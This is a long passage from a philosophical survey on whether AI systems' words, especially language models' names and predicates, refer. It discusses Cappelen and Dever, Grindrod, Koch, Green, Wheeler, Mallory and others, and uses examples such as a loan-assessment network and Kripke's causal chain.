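Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models in much the same form that Kripke and Putnam developed for people. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also start from externalism but argue that its usual versions are too specific to humans to apply to machines unchanged. Their book, published the year before ChatGPT was released, is about neural networks in general, and its main example is a loan-assessment system that can't hold a conversation.

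Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage. The bank passes her details to SmartCredit, a neural network, which labels her "high risk", and she doesn't get the loan. Lucie will want to know why the network gave that output, and a field of research called explainable AI tries to answer such questions. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the output mean that Lucie is high risk in the first place. The network turns numbers into other numbers, and its developers could have had it print "blue" or switch on a lamp instead of printing "high risk". If the output isn't about risk at all, an account of how the network arrived at it won't tell Lucie why lending to her is risky.

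*Making AI Intelligible* assumes that AI systems' outputs at least seem to have content, that is, to be about something and to say something about it. In a review, Mahant calls this the book's essential premise. As Mahant describes it, the outputs seem to mean what the same words would mean from a person, and the book's task is to explain how they could.

One might reply that "high risk" is an English phrase, so it means what it means in English. But SmartCredit's printing the phrase doesn't show that it is using the phrase as English speakers do, and Kripke's account, which might have shown this, does not fit. SmartCredit never performed a baptism, in which it singled out a property and decided to call it "high risk". Nor did it pick up the phrase from other speakers, since the developers simply built the label in. And it has no intention to keep the reference of whoever used the phrase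 before. (By 2025 Cappelen and Dever were arguing that language models do have intentions, but nothing in the book depends on that.)

### Taking the human details out

Cappelen and Dever don't infer that SmartCredit's output is meaningless, because they think Kripke described how people refer, and machines might refer in another way. Their method, called anthropocentric abstraction, is to take a theory of human reference, ask what each detail specific to humans contributes, and replace it with a broader condition that both people and machines could meet. Donald Davidson, for example, tied what speakers mean to whatever makes best sense of their actions, given what they perceive. An abstracted version could replace perception with data input and action with data output.

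They first apply the method to Kripke's theory, using the predicate "high risk", and look for substitutes for the baptism and the chain of speakers. For SmartCredit, training replaces the baptism as the step that anchors a word to something. Suppose the developers feed in the records of past borrowers and adjust the weights until the network outputs "high risk" for most of those who failed to repay. This ties the output to a property of real people, though no one ever points at a defaulter and names the property.

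Transmission also needs a substitute for the human intention to conform to earlier use. That intention matters because it makes later uses of a word depend on earlier ones, and other things can produce such dependence. If the bank copies the trained weights to another branch, the copy's outputs depend on how the original was trained, and it would be odd to say that the new machine's "high risk" has no meaning yet.

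But the *qua* problem returns here. The borrowers who defaulted may also have been mostly young and mostly tenants. Training ties the output to people who were all of these things at once, so training alone doesn't show that the output stands for risk rather than a mixture of youth and renting. The developers' purposes could settle the matter, but then the account depends on human intentions again. That is less of a problem for Cappelen and Dever than it sounds, because they set out to do without intentions in the *machine*, and an externalist can accept that other people's intentions help to fix what the machine's output means.

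For names they turn to Gareth Evans, who suggested in 1973 that a speaker associates a body of information, now often called a mental file, with a name, and that the name refers to the dominant causal source of that information. Unlike the description theory, this allows the information to be about something without being true of it. If Jonah was a real prophet, he is the source of the stories about him even if they are nearly all legend. The theory also explains how "Madagascar" could change its reference from the mainland to the island, since sailors' and traders' information under that name came increasingly from the island.

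Cappelen and Dever replace the speaker's file with the information that training supplies. A name the network uses then refers to the dominant causal source of the information it received under that name, whether or not the network has a mind. This carries over to language models more easily than the proposal about baptism does. A model's training text contains many sentences with "Peano" in them, and most of their content, including some of the errors, derives from the life and work of one Italian mathematician. The account needs something more to handle names with many bearers, such as "Muhammad", a difficulty that Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise against models.

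A name and a predicate don't make a statement by themselves. A sheet of paper with "Lucie" and "high risk" written on it could be a list. Cappelen and Dever begin here from an account of human language on which a speaker joins the two by an act of predication, applying the property to the thing. SmartCredit may be incapable of such acts, so they look for a substitute in teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning by what things are for. A heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to. If SmartCredit's outputs have the function of sorting applicants by risk, because developers designed them for it or because training favoured weights that did it well, then the output for Lucie applies "high risk" to her, and is mistaken if she would have repaid.

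Cappelen and Dever therefore take their treatment of predicates from Kripke, of names from Evans and of predication from teleosemantics, without endorsing any of them. They offer them as examples of how to adapt a theory, whichever theory turns out to be right. This makes the book hard to refute, but it leaves readers with a method and several possible answers to the question of what a given network's outputs stand for.

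### Whose knowledge counts

Since several theories are available, we need a reason to prefer one over the others. Cappelen and Dever distinguish three levels, which they illustrate in later work with the name "Aristotle".

- Semantics states what the word stands for: "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle.
- Metasemantics explains why it does: Aristotle is at the origin of the causal chain of uses that leads to ours.
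- Meta-metasemantics explains why the chain, and not something else such as the descriptions in speakers' heads, settles the matter.

A possible answer at the third level is that people use names to pass on information and build up knowledge about distant things they track imperfectly. Names serve this purpose better if their reference follows the chain. If it followed the descriptions, a community that had Aristotle's biography wrong could not discover the error, because its name would refer to whoever fitted the wrong biography.

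Cappelen and Dever propose a rule that generalises this thought. Timothy Williamson suggested that the right interpretation of a speaker is the one that maximises the speaker's knowledge. That doesn't help us interpret SmartCredit if SmartCredit knows nothing, so Cappelen and Dever consider the knowledge of the people who interpret it. Their rule is to prefer the theory of what makes a machine's outputs mean what they do that maximises the interpreter's knowledge. A loan officer can learn something from a well-trained network by reading "high risk" as "unlikely to repay", but would learn nothing by reading it as "left-handed".

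This makes what a machine's words stand for depend to some extent on what people want to know. But if those interests only help to select a theory, and the theory is causal, then causes determine what each output is about, and nobody can change that by wanting something else. Similarly, the people who defined the metre chose a length that suited them, but they can't choose how many metres tall a door is.

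Interests matter a second time, though, in determining which source is "dominant". Evans said that the dominant source of a body of information need not be the one that supplied the most of it, and that a speaker's reasons for being interested in the thing also count. SmartCredit isn't interested in anything, so the only interests left are those of its interpreters. Suppose the bank has accidentally merged the records of Lucie and another customer, Lucy. Nine-tenths of the entries are Lucy's card payments, but the salary and the debts are Lucie's. Somebody deciding on a mortgage cares about the salary and the debts, while the marketing department cares about the shopping. If their interests help to decide which source is dominant, the same output could be about Lucie when used for the mortgage decision and about Lucy when used for marketing.

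An externalist might well object to giving the reader's interests this role, having argued that what a word stands for is not up to the reader. But the merged file carries information about both women, and the reader's interests only determine which of these existing connections matters. The picnicker who reads a sentence about Peano in an ant trail has no such connection to draw on. The ants would have walked the same way if Peano had never lived, so no reading of their trail could give anyone knowledge of him.

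A more practical worry is that the rule may count the machine's mistakes as truths. If SmartCredit responded mainly to postcodes, it would label people from poor districts "high risk" even when they would repay. If "high risk" were then read as "lives in a poor district", its outputs would nearly always be true, and Lucie could no longer complain that the network was wrong about her. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the bank already knows her address and would learn nothing from the output on this reading. But the example suggests that the rule is safer for choosing a general theory, as they intend it, than for deciding what a particular output means. Used for particular outputs, it would tend to favour whichever reading hides the machine's mistakes.

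### Could a machine use our words for something else?

The book looks for theories broad enough to cover both people and machines. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider the possibility that no such theory exists. A system might have alien content, which is content that no human has, or an alien metasemantics, which means that what fixes its content is unlike what fixes ours. One doesn't require the other, since a machine could have ordinary content that is fixed in an unfamiliar way.

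Their main example of alien content is a system that searches for the reason people in some community are dying younger. It goes through medical records, weather, court judgments, social media and traffic data, and identifies a crucial factor, which shows up in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be an unknown disease that doctors only need to name, or it may not fit any category that people use, in which case we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

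The strangeness is obvious in that example, but we might not notice it in a language model. OpenAI's GPT-3 produces grammatical English, but Cappelen and Dever deny that this guarantees its words have their English meanings. The model could be using our words to express contents of its own. Those contents might not even be true or false, and might be something like constraints on probabilities.

Their point about metasemantics bears more directly on Mandelkern and Linzen. They point out that causal chains fix the reference of names in human languages only as a contingent fact. Kripke's arguments begin from how people behave. We judge that the truth of a sentence containing a name depends on the person at the origin of the chain, and we accept correction from experts. If we had ignored the history of our names and refused to defer to anybody, the description theory would have been true of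 our language. So the chain behind "Peano" fixes what *we* refer to because of how we treat names, and it might not do this for a system that treats them differently.

Mandelkern and Linzen can keep their claim that the strings in a model's training text have histories of referential use. But this claim now gives weaker support to the conclusion that the model's own words refer, because a model could take over the strings and their histories without the practice that gives those histories their authority. Cappelen and Dever say we could let the standing conventions of English fix the meanings of GPT-3's sentences, but that we don't have to. Much of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages, and they suggest that the way Common Crawl extracts and stores text may help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white".

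They call all this exploratory, but explain why not every account of content is acceptable. Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, follows no conventions and belongs to no causal chain of uses. Alex answers that these are human standards, and that the position of a rock's quartz crystals determines what it says. He has not justified this answer. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so creatures without banks or jobs could have one if they lived by bartering and their bartering collapsed, but not just because they all needed haircuts. Similarly, someone who proposes an alien way of fixing content has to show that it is the kind of thing that could give rise to content.

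By that standard, the Common Crawl suggestion is more like the quartz example than the bartering one. Cappelen and Dever don't say how a method of storing web pages could make a sentence true in some circumstances and false in others, and it is hard to see how it could. Their own rule about knowledge also counts against the suggestion. A person who takes a model's sentence "Peano was born in 1858" at face value learns when Peano was born, but would learn nothing if the sentence had an alien meaning that nobody can state. Even if the model did have some content of its own in mind, its words might keep their public meaning, as "rats" does when a speaker says it while thinking of cats. The possibility of alien content is less troubling for the English that language models produce than for systems like the one that studies lifespans, whose categories no speech community has used before, and perhaps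 for the internal workings of language models.

Where content really is alien, Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of coping. People can look for a content of their own that plays a similar role, as "I am in pain" can stand in for "ouch" although it reports the pain instead of expressing it. Or they can adopt the machine's category by deferring to it. Stipulating that "gloobish" means "having whatever feature makes the machine's red light flash" is easy, but it doesn't help us understand the feature. Using "gloobish" for the feature itself is harder, because we would have to know what kind of deference, if any, lets people acquire content from a machine. Alien content also limits the instructions people can give machines. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, but nobody can give that instruction to a system that has neither the concept of injury nor another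 concept close enough to it.

### When a cause is only a cause

Causal theories of reference have to explain why something should represent its cause. Smoke comes from fire, but it isn't a statement about fire and is never false. The "dominant causal source" account faces an especially simple form of this objection. Nearly everything written under the name "Sherlock Holmes" goes back to Arthur Conan Doyle, but the name doesn't refer to him. Common Crawl's software helped supply the text from which GPT-3 learned thousands of different names, but those names don't all refer to a web crawler.

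Cappelen and Dever give part of a reply in their chapter on names, where they use Williamson's condition that a causal connection to a thing is a channel for referring to it only if it is also a channel for gaining knowledge about it. This rules out Conan Doyle as the referent of "Holmes", because a reader who took the name to stand for him would come to believe, falsely, that he was a detective who lodged in Baker Street with Dr Watson. The condition also handles the crawler example, but it doesn't rule out smoke referring to fire, since people gain knowledge of fires from smoke all the time. It helps to identify the right cause, but it doesn't explain how an output can be wrong about its cause, and this possibility of error is what separates representing a thing from merely being an effect of it.

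Appealing to function answers this objection better. In the book's last chapter, Cappelen and Dever ask what makes a network a stop-sign detector. A few stickers on a stop sign can lead an image classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. We could call this an error or say that the network correctly detected a certain pattern of pixels, and its arithmetic is the same on either description. If its makers trained it to find stop signs and drivers rely on it for that, we have a good reason to call the label an error. So the best answer to the objection combines the chapter on names with the one on predication. The source of the information determines whom an output is about, and the output's function makes it something that can be false. Cappelen and Dever endorse neither framework, so they are not committed to this answer, but it is the one their materials support.

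It works for SmartCredit because everybody knows what SmartCredit is for, but it is less clear whether a language model has a suitable function. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, examines a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. On their view, a state represents something only if it has a causal or informational link to that thing and belongs to a system with a world-involving function, one that concerns things outside the system. A frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has misrepresented the dirt as a fly, because evolution gave it the function of catching flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models have the link through text, just as people today have a link to Aristotle. The function is harder to find, because in the first stage of training a model learns only to predict words. Grindrod adds that a model could learn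 to predict a sophisticated artificial language whose words stood for nothing, and might do it just as well.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that when human raters reward true answers during post-training, the model may acquire the function of matching its outputs to the world. They also suggest that a worked example in a prompt may set a standard of correctness, and that a model which has read enough games of noughts and crosses may pick up the rules as standards. Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as post-training should determine whether a model's words mean anything, when the first stage of training accounts for most of what is impressive about models. Calling post-training marginal was reasonable in early 2024, but developers have since come to rely on it for much of their models' skill at mathematics and programming. The argument wasn't strong even then, since on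 Kripke's account a baptism that takes only a moment can fix what a name stands for over many centuries.

### Borrowing a practice ready-made

Grindrod proposes that we stop asking whether a model's internal states represent anything. Theories of mental content explain how a thought or perception comes to be about something. Since models produce words, Grindrod thinks we should instead apply theories of linguistic content, which explain how words and utterances come to be about something. Unlike a thought, an utterance can rely on a language that other people have already set up. Intentions may well have been necessary to set up that language, but Grindrod, following Emma Borg, argues that this doesn't mean everyone who later uses it needs them.

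On Grindrod's reading, Ruth Millikan's theory of language requires the least of a speaker's mind. Millikan holds that words survive because using them in a certain way benefits both speakers and hearers, so people keep using them that way. A word's meaning depends on this history of reproduction, not on what happens in a speaker's mind each time. A model's training text records words serving their functions, and a model that has learned when people use a word will reproduce it partly because of its function. The ants aren't reproducing words, because their trail matches an English sentence by coincidence.

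Grindrod also wants to exclude bigram models, which pick each word based only on the word before it. Grindrod argues that their statistics are too shallow for a word's function to explain why they produce it. This exclusion is hard to defend. A bigram model prints "Peano" after "Giuseppe" because people have used the two words together to name a man, so the function does explain the output, if only a little. Perhaps meaningful use comes in degrees. If it doesn't, Millikan's theory may imply that more machines use words meaningfully than Grindrod would like.

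The other theory is Evans's later one, from 1982. His earlier theory, the one used in *Making AI Intelligible*, focused on where the information in a single file came from. In the later theory, the information belongs to a community as part of a naming practice, and people take part in the practice in two ways. Producers deal with the named thing directly, can recognise it, and add what they learn to the shared information. Consumers know the thing only through what others say. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Consumers use a name as fully as producers do, though the practice would not exist without producers.

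Grindrod classes language models as consumers. They can answer questions about a name's bearer and rephrase the answers, which shows that they have stored the kind of information that circulates with the name. Even early models such as BERT and GPT-2 did fairly well, without special training, at telling whether a name in a sentence belonged to a person, a place or an organisation. Grindrod thus accepts Bender and Koller's point that models take no part in the interactions with things that keep words connected to the world, and that they depend on people who do, but denies that their words are therefore empty. Models now depend less completely on people. Many take in images, and a model that runs a program to find out why it crashes gets information from the program itself, so for some names a model may be on its way to becoming a producer.

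Grindrod changes much less than Cappelen and Dever do. SmartCredit needed a substitute for baptism because nobody had shown that its label belonged to an existing practice. A language model's names come from practices that already have their producers, so Grindrod needs no new account of how the names were first attached to things. Grindrod's one change is to keep Evans's naming practices but drop his requirement that a speaker manifest an intention to take part in a particular one. Evans included that requirement mainly to settle which practice a speaker was taking part in when several things share a name.

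## Must whoever uses a word intend to keep its reference?

Kripke required that someone who learns a name intend, when learning it, to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. A woman who names her pet aardvark "Napoleon" has no such intention, so she isn't talking about the emperor when she says that Napoleon needs feeding.

The condition threatens the claim that models inherit reference, because it is not at all obvious that a model intends anything. Ostertag points out that Kripke avoided causal language when he described how speakers pass a name on, although he sometimes wrote of a causal or historical connection between a name and its baptism. On this reading, the intention to keep the reference links each speaker to the one before. An externalist then can't show that a model refers to Napoleon just by pointing to sentences about him in its training text, since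 someone who hears the emperor's name and gives it to a pet aardvark also has a causal link to him, but doesn't refer to him when calling the aardvark "Napoleon".

How serious the threat is depends on what kind of intention a speaker needs. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick version of the requirement from a thin one. On the thick version, a speaker's word refers to x if and only if she intends it to stand for whatever fits some cluster of her substantive beliefs about x. This is close to the description theory, and Luke is a counterexample. He intends "Peano" to stand for whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved that, but Luke still refers to Peano.

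On the thin version, the speaker only has to intend the word to refer to whatever its history in the speech community makes it refer to. Requiring speakers to consciously think "I am using this name for whoever my speech community uses it for" would be too demanding, because many people who refer successfully never think about speech communities. The least demanding reading requires only an implicit sense of being one speaker among others and an implicit intention to use the word as they do. A child who asks whether Napoleon was short can have both without being able to explain what reference is.

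Mandelkern and Linzen say that Luke meets this last requirement, that ants don't, and that language models are a much harder case. People readily say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, and models may learn to represent writers' intentions because this helps them predict what a writer will say next. But perhaps intending requires consciousness, an understanding of other minds, or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

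The warning is fair, and it answers the objection that a model has no clear idea of a speech community. But it doesn't answer sceptics' more basic doubt about whether models want things and try to get them by talking, as even a child without that idea does. Representing other people's intentions doesn't settle the matter either, since a detective can work out what a burglar intends to do without intending to do it.

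There are four possible answers for language models. They might intend to keep a word's reference, their design might do what that intention does in people, Kripke might be wrong to require it, or their words might not refer.

### Design in place of intention

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, gives the fullest defence of the idea that design can replace the intention to keep a word's reference. Koch assumes that current models have no mental states, which makes the idea harder to defend. If models turn out to have minds, the case for reference will only get stronger. Like Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch is asking about semantic reference.

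Koch first works out what Kripke's condition should require of people. There are three possible requirements, and each could apply either when a speaker first learns a name or every time the speaker uses it.

| What the condition might require | When first learning the name | At each later use |
|---|---|---|
| An intention to refer to a particular person, who is in fact the name's bearer | Too strong | Too strong |
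| An intention to refer to whomever others use the name for | Plausible for people | Too strong |
| No intention to use the name differently from others | Not enough | Enough |

The requirement in the first row seems to demand that speakers know who the bearer is, which the causal theory was meant to make unnecessary. The requirement in the second row is too strong for later uses, because people mostly use names automatically while thinking about what they want to say. But something like it is plausible when a speaker first picks up a name. Nobody joins a chain just by making a sound that others have made, so something has to tie the newcomer's future use to other people's past use. Koch holds that once that tie exists, the name keeps its reference unless the speaker forms a contrary intention.

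The philosophers Kipper and Soysal objected to a similar view of Devitt's. They argued that if the intention matters only at first hearing, then someone who once deferred to others could never give the name a new reference later, which is absurd. Koch replies that a contrary intention can change the reference at any time. The aardvark's owner, for example, might have talked about the emperor for years before she bought the animal. But Koch adds that this doesn't mean every use needs a supporting intention.

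So a model needs something that links its future use of a name to past use, and Koch says that training provides it. Developers train a model to predict human text, and so to apply words "in just the same way" as that text does. Kripke wanted to exclude people who knowingly depart from common usage. Requiring an intention is one way to do this, and building a system that cannot depart from common usage is another. Koch grants that developers could train a system to deviate from human usage, but says they don't. The argument relies on the first stage of training, and post-training might weaken this link.

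This is again the method of *Making AI Intelligible*, which is to identify what a detail of the human case contributes and then look for something else that contributes the same. The method needs less invention here than for SmartCredit, because a language model takes over names that already have bearers.

A model can sometimes depart from common usage. If the woman tells a chatbot that Napoleon is her aardvark and asks what Napoleon should eat, a good model will suggest ants and termites, and its "Napoleon" will refer to the aardvark. But the woman gave the aardvark that name, and the model kept her reference, as Kripke required of a hearer.

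"Madagascar" is a harder case for Koch. The name shifted from the mainland to the island although nobody intended to change its reference, so the lack of an intention to change a name's reference can't always be enough to preserve it. Koch replies that the names models use also refer according to the theories Evans and Devitt developed to handle such cases.

Koch also has some sympathy for the view that a model always speaker-refers to whatever its words semantically refer to, though the argument doesn't depend on it. The view fits badly with models that process images. If such a model is given a photograph of Jones raking leaves and prints that Smith is raking them, we would want to say that it mistook Jones for Smith, as we would say of a person.

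### Green's objections and a rival argument

Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that models' names refer but thinks Koch's argument is needlessly controversial. Green first objects that Koch overlooks a possible reading of the condition, on which each use requires an intention, but usually an implicit one, like those that guide walking and eating. This reading is close to Mandelkern and Linzen's least demanding version. Suppose a woman has used the name "Obama" several times and then tells us that she had no intention of referring to anyone. She had no contrary intention either, so by Koch's standard she referred to Obama. Green thinks that what she told us would make us doubt that she did.

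If it turned out that a speaker had been reading sentences about Obama aloud to test a microphone, we would doubt that *she* was talking about him. But the name in those sentences would still refer to Obama, and the sentences would still be true or false of him.

Green mainly objects to the phrase "in just the same way". Models turn words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, based on how the words are distributed across a huge body of text, and people don't appear to learn or use words like that. Models also differ from people in what they can do with words. A training text may record somebody describing a beach ball in plain view as red, or apologizing. Green says a model cannot see the ball, and Koch has declined to credit models with the mental sophistication that an apology requires.

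Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that neither difference matters. The claim was that developers build models to carry on human usage, by whatever mechanism. As for beach balls, the causal theory began from the observation that speakers need not be able to recognise what they name, and a person who for some reason can't apologise can still refer to Obama. Koch is right about both. (Many models now take in images, so the beach ball is a dated example anyway.)

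The exchange does show that Koch's phrase is ambiguous, though. If using a name "in just the same way" includes using it for the same thing, Koch has assumed the conclusion. If it only means putting the name in the same sorts of sentences, it doesn't guarantee the same reference, since people on Earth and Twin Earth put "water" in the same sentences. Koch needs to add where the pattern of use came from. A model from Earth and a model from Twin Earth could have identical weights, but their words would differ in reference because each model carries on the usage of a different community. So what a model's words refer to depends as much on the history of its training text as on its design.

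Green would rather do without the causal theory, and relies on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called the phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language with a grammar. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, while treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. Even then "mbwa" refers to dogs, which explains how people can say something true without knowing what they are saying. Dust that settled into the same shapes on a countertop would not form words, because grammar had no influence on how it fell.

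Models are sensitive to grammar, so in Green's view they perform phatic acts and their words have their standard meanings. This argument has the advantages of covering words such as "every" and "might", which nobody introduced by a baptism, and of not requiring models to resemble people. It also exposes a gap in a popular argument for scepticism. In the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues observed that no communicative intent lies behind a model's text and concluded that the text has no meaning. Green answers that words can have meaning even when the speaker means nothing by them.

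Koch makes two objections. The first is that phatic acts need intentions too. Austin wrote of uttering words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, and Koch takes this to mean that the speaker must intend them to belong to it. A cough that sounds exactly like "go" is not a use of the word "go". In an example from Searle, an American soldier captured by Italian troops tries to pass for a German by reciting a German sentence he doesn't understand. Koch says the soldier performs a phatic act only if he intends his sounds to count as a sentence of German.

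The other objection is that grammar cannot link a name to its bearer. Suppose Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", and someone Koch has never heard of happens to have that name. Koch hasn't referred to that person, however good Koch's English is.

The objection about made-up names is convincing. Green could answer that "Buguhajorishka" isn't part of Koch's vocabulary, but would then have to explain what makes "Peano" part of a model's vocabulary and the name of that particular man. The obvious explanation is that the model got the name from people who were using it for him. So Green needs something like the causal chain, at least for names.

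The objection about intentions is weaker, and Koch can hardly make it consistently. Green's account already excludes the cough, because grammar plays no part in producing one. If a model's design can do for reference what an intention does in people, it is hard to see why the same design couldn't make the model's output count as English. Koch concludes instead that a system without intentions performs no phatic acts, and even that it produces only a likeness of language. This seems to contradict the earlier paper, which was meant to bring us closer to the view that mindless models produce real language.

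### Messages or data?

The philosopher Samuel Wheeler thinks Koch has misdescribed training. He argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that when a developer trains a model on internet posts, the posts serve only as data about which words tend to follow which. Somebody could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, and the fact that Kant and A. J. Ayer meant something by their sentences would not affect the count. Luke read his article as a message about Peano, but on Wheeler's view a model takes in no messages, so he concludes that no chain of communication runs through its training.

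Yet Wheeler also thinks that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false, because its designers built it to answer people's questions truthfully. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it has no intentions. Wheeler also imagines a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and get automatic messages from the same bank. Each message is about one Samuel or the other, even if nobody at the bank has ever thought of either, because of a standing arrangement between the bank and its customers. Designers' purposes can similarly give meaning to what a model prints. In the terms of Millikan, whose theory Grindrod also uses, the model has a function, and Wheeler thinks this function comes from the designers' intentions.

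Wheeler partly relies on ChatGPT's account of how it works. This is weak evidence because, by the same account, such answers repeat published descriptions and don't come from inspecting the model's workings. The answers also support both sides. One that Wheeler prints describes the model's words as inheriting "their referential networks from human sources", which is roughly Koch's view.

The comparison with counting is also misleading, because training produces a system that goes on to write sentences with the same names in them, while a count of "and" produces a number. A typesetter working in a language he can't read is a closer comparison. He treats the letters as shapes to put in order, but the names on the printed page still refer, so treating words as data doesn't by itself stop them from referring. Unlike the typesetter, a model composes new sentences, and something has to connect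 those with earlier usage. Koch and Wheeler both say that the model's design does this.

Wheeler and Koch agree about much else. Neither credits the model with intentions of its own. Wheeler accepts that the people who wrote the training text had to mean something by it, and says that an exact duplicate of a language model would not be stating truths if it had come into being by accident. In the reply to Green, Koch says that models' "human inventors" built them to continue human usage, which is close to what Wheeler says about purposes. Whether to call the result a chain is mostly a question of terminology.

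Koch and Wheeler differ more over what the design is for. Koch's view requires that developers design models to continue human usage, while Wheeler's requires that they design them to give true answers. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to predict text, just as an experiment, and it prints that Peano was Italian. The sentence is true on Koch's view, but on Wheeler's it may be neither true nor false until somebody decides to make the system useful for answering questions. Koch's verdict is more plausible, because such a decision doesn't seem enough to give a sentence a truth value.

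Wheeler also suggests that ChatGPT treats names rather like descriptions, much as Searle thought people do. As an account of reference, this gives the wrong result in Kripke's story, where Schmidt proved the theorem credited to Gödel. The training text describes Gödel as the man who proved the theorem, so the model's "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt. A user who asked whether Gödel proved it would get a true statement about Schmidt, which can't be what the designers wanted. Descriptions may well help a model identify which Tom Jones a user means, but on Wheeler's own account of purposes they shouldn't determine what the name refers to. If we set that suggestion aside, Wheeler and Koch agree about what a chatbot's names refer to and disagree mainly about why.

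### Reference without deference

In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch (2024) challenge the requirement that Koch and Wheeler try to avoid. They defend pure externalism, on which speakers can share content without deferring to experts or to their community. In their view, the deference requirement is left over from descriptivism, and several founders of externalism, including Burge, never imposed it.

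An externalist has reason to be suspicious of this demand. The intention to use "Peano" for whoever others call "Peano" contains a description of Peano, the same one that some modern descriptivists offer in answer to Kripke. If every speaker must have this intention, reference again depends on something in the speaker's head.

An externalist who drops Kripke's condition needs another way to explain why the aardvark's name doesn't refer to Napoleon. A natural explanation is that the owner performed a new baptism. On that account, a name keeps its reference by default and loses it only when somebody does something to change it. "Santa Claus" is a difficulty for this account, because the name seems to have drifted away from the saint without anyone rebaptising anything. But Kripke's condition doesn't explain the case any better, since a child who hears about Santa Claus presumably intends to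 use the name as other people do.

Ostertag mentions that Cappelen and Deutsch's view, if correct, would remove the obstacle to models' reference. It would matter less to Koch, who asks for something that ties a newcomer's use of a name to earlier use, because a pure externalist needs such a tie too. Otherwise, if a random letter generator happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher", its output would be about Kripke.

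### Do models have intentions after all?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) challenge the assumption that models have no mental states. They start from the observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers that it is Paris. They argue that whatever answers questions performs speech acts, that speech acts are actions, and that whatever performs actions has intentions that set the goals of those actions. They similarly infer knowledge from reliable answers and belief from knowledge, and conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Their argument needs an action only to be strong evidence of an intention, and they don't insist that these connections hold by definition. They set questions about consciousness aside.

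If they are right, models should easily meet the thin version of Kripke's condition. A system that intends to answer a question about Napoleon presumably intends, at least implicitly, to use the name for the person the user asked about. Cappelen and Dever also give an example in which ChatGPT credits *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell. When told that Gareth Evans wrote the book, it accepts the correction and changes its answer. We would expect the same from a speaker who was using the title for the book that other people use it for.

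One could object that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove, because someone who thinks that ChatGPT only produces strings that look like answers will deny that it answers anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that when we say ChatGPT answers questions, we are not speaking loosely or pretending, and that we find out about other people's minds without first examining their neurons. They also criticise the inference from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player.

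They are right that that inference fails, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT answers questions in the sense their argument needs. A recorded message can tell a caller when a shop opens, and we might say that it answered the caller's question without supposing that it intended to. Unlike the recording, ChatGPT responds flexibly to questions nobody anticipated. This flexibility may be evidence that ChatGPT intends to answer, but we need some account of intention to say whether it is.

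In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) check whether models satisfy existing theories of the mind. They look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief and desire involves some combination of the two. The evidence for representations is strong. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a second system, called a probe, to identify from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

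Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action less clear. A model's outputs would have to be stable enough to be best explained as promoting its goals. Models' behavior in games suggests this, but Goldstein and Levinstein call the data inconclusive. The evidence about action matters more for Kripke's condition, because intending largely consists in being set to do something, and a system could represent an Othello board perfectly without intending anything. Models that spend hours on a programming task, and try another approach when a test fails, provide better evidence of intention than a chatbot naming the capital of France. Even so, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that literal meaning requires a particular kind of intention, which models cannot plausibly have.

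### Useful make-believe

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) accepts the sceptical conclusion. A chatbot has no communicative intentions and follows no linguistic conventions, so on widely held theories its outputs should be meaningless. A causal chain may connect its outputs to the training text, but Mallory objects, in a sentence Koch quotes, that "it is not secured by intentional repetitions on the part of the machine". Yet people do learn from chatbots, and trusting a chatbot can be more rational than trusting another person.

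Mallory reconciles these claims by treating our dealings with chatbots as make-believe. On this view, the outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". People can use make-believe to convey facts about real things. In an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, someone explains where the town of Crotone is by saying that it is on the arch of the Italian boot. Italy isn't a boot, but pretending it is helps the listener find Crotone on a map. Similarly, we can gain real knowledge by pretending that a chatbot is telling us something. Mallory calls this quasi-testimony, and we learn from it somewhat as we learn from a scientific instrument.

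Mallory's make-believe account explains how people can learn from words that don't refer, so the fact that people learn from chatbots doesn't prove that chatbots' words refer. But the make-believe needs rules. When a chatbot prints that a drug causes drowsiness, we must pretend that it has told us about that drug and not another. The natural rule is to take the drug's name to refer to whatever it refers to in the writing the model learned from. Mallory's account would then use the same history as Koch's, and the two would differ only over whether the chatbot's words literally refer.

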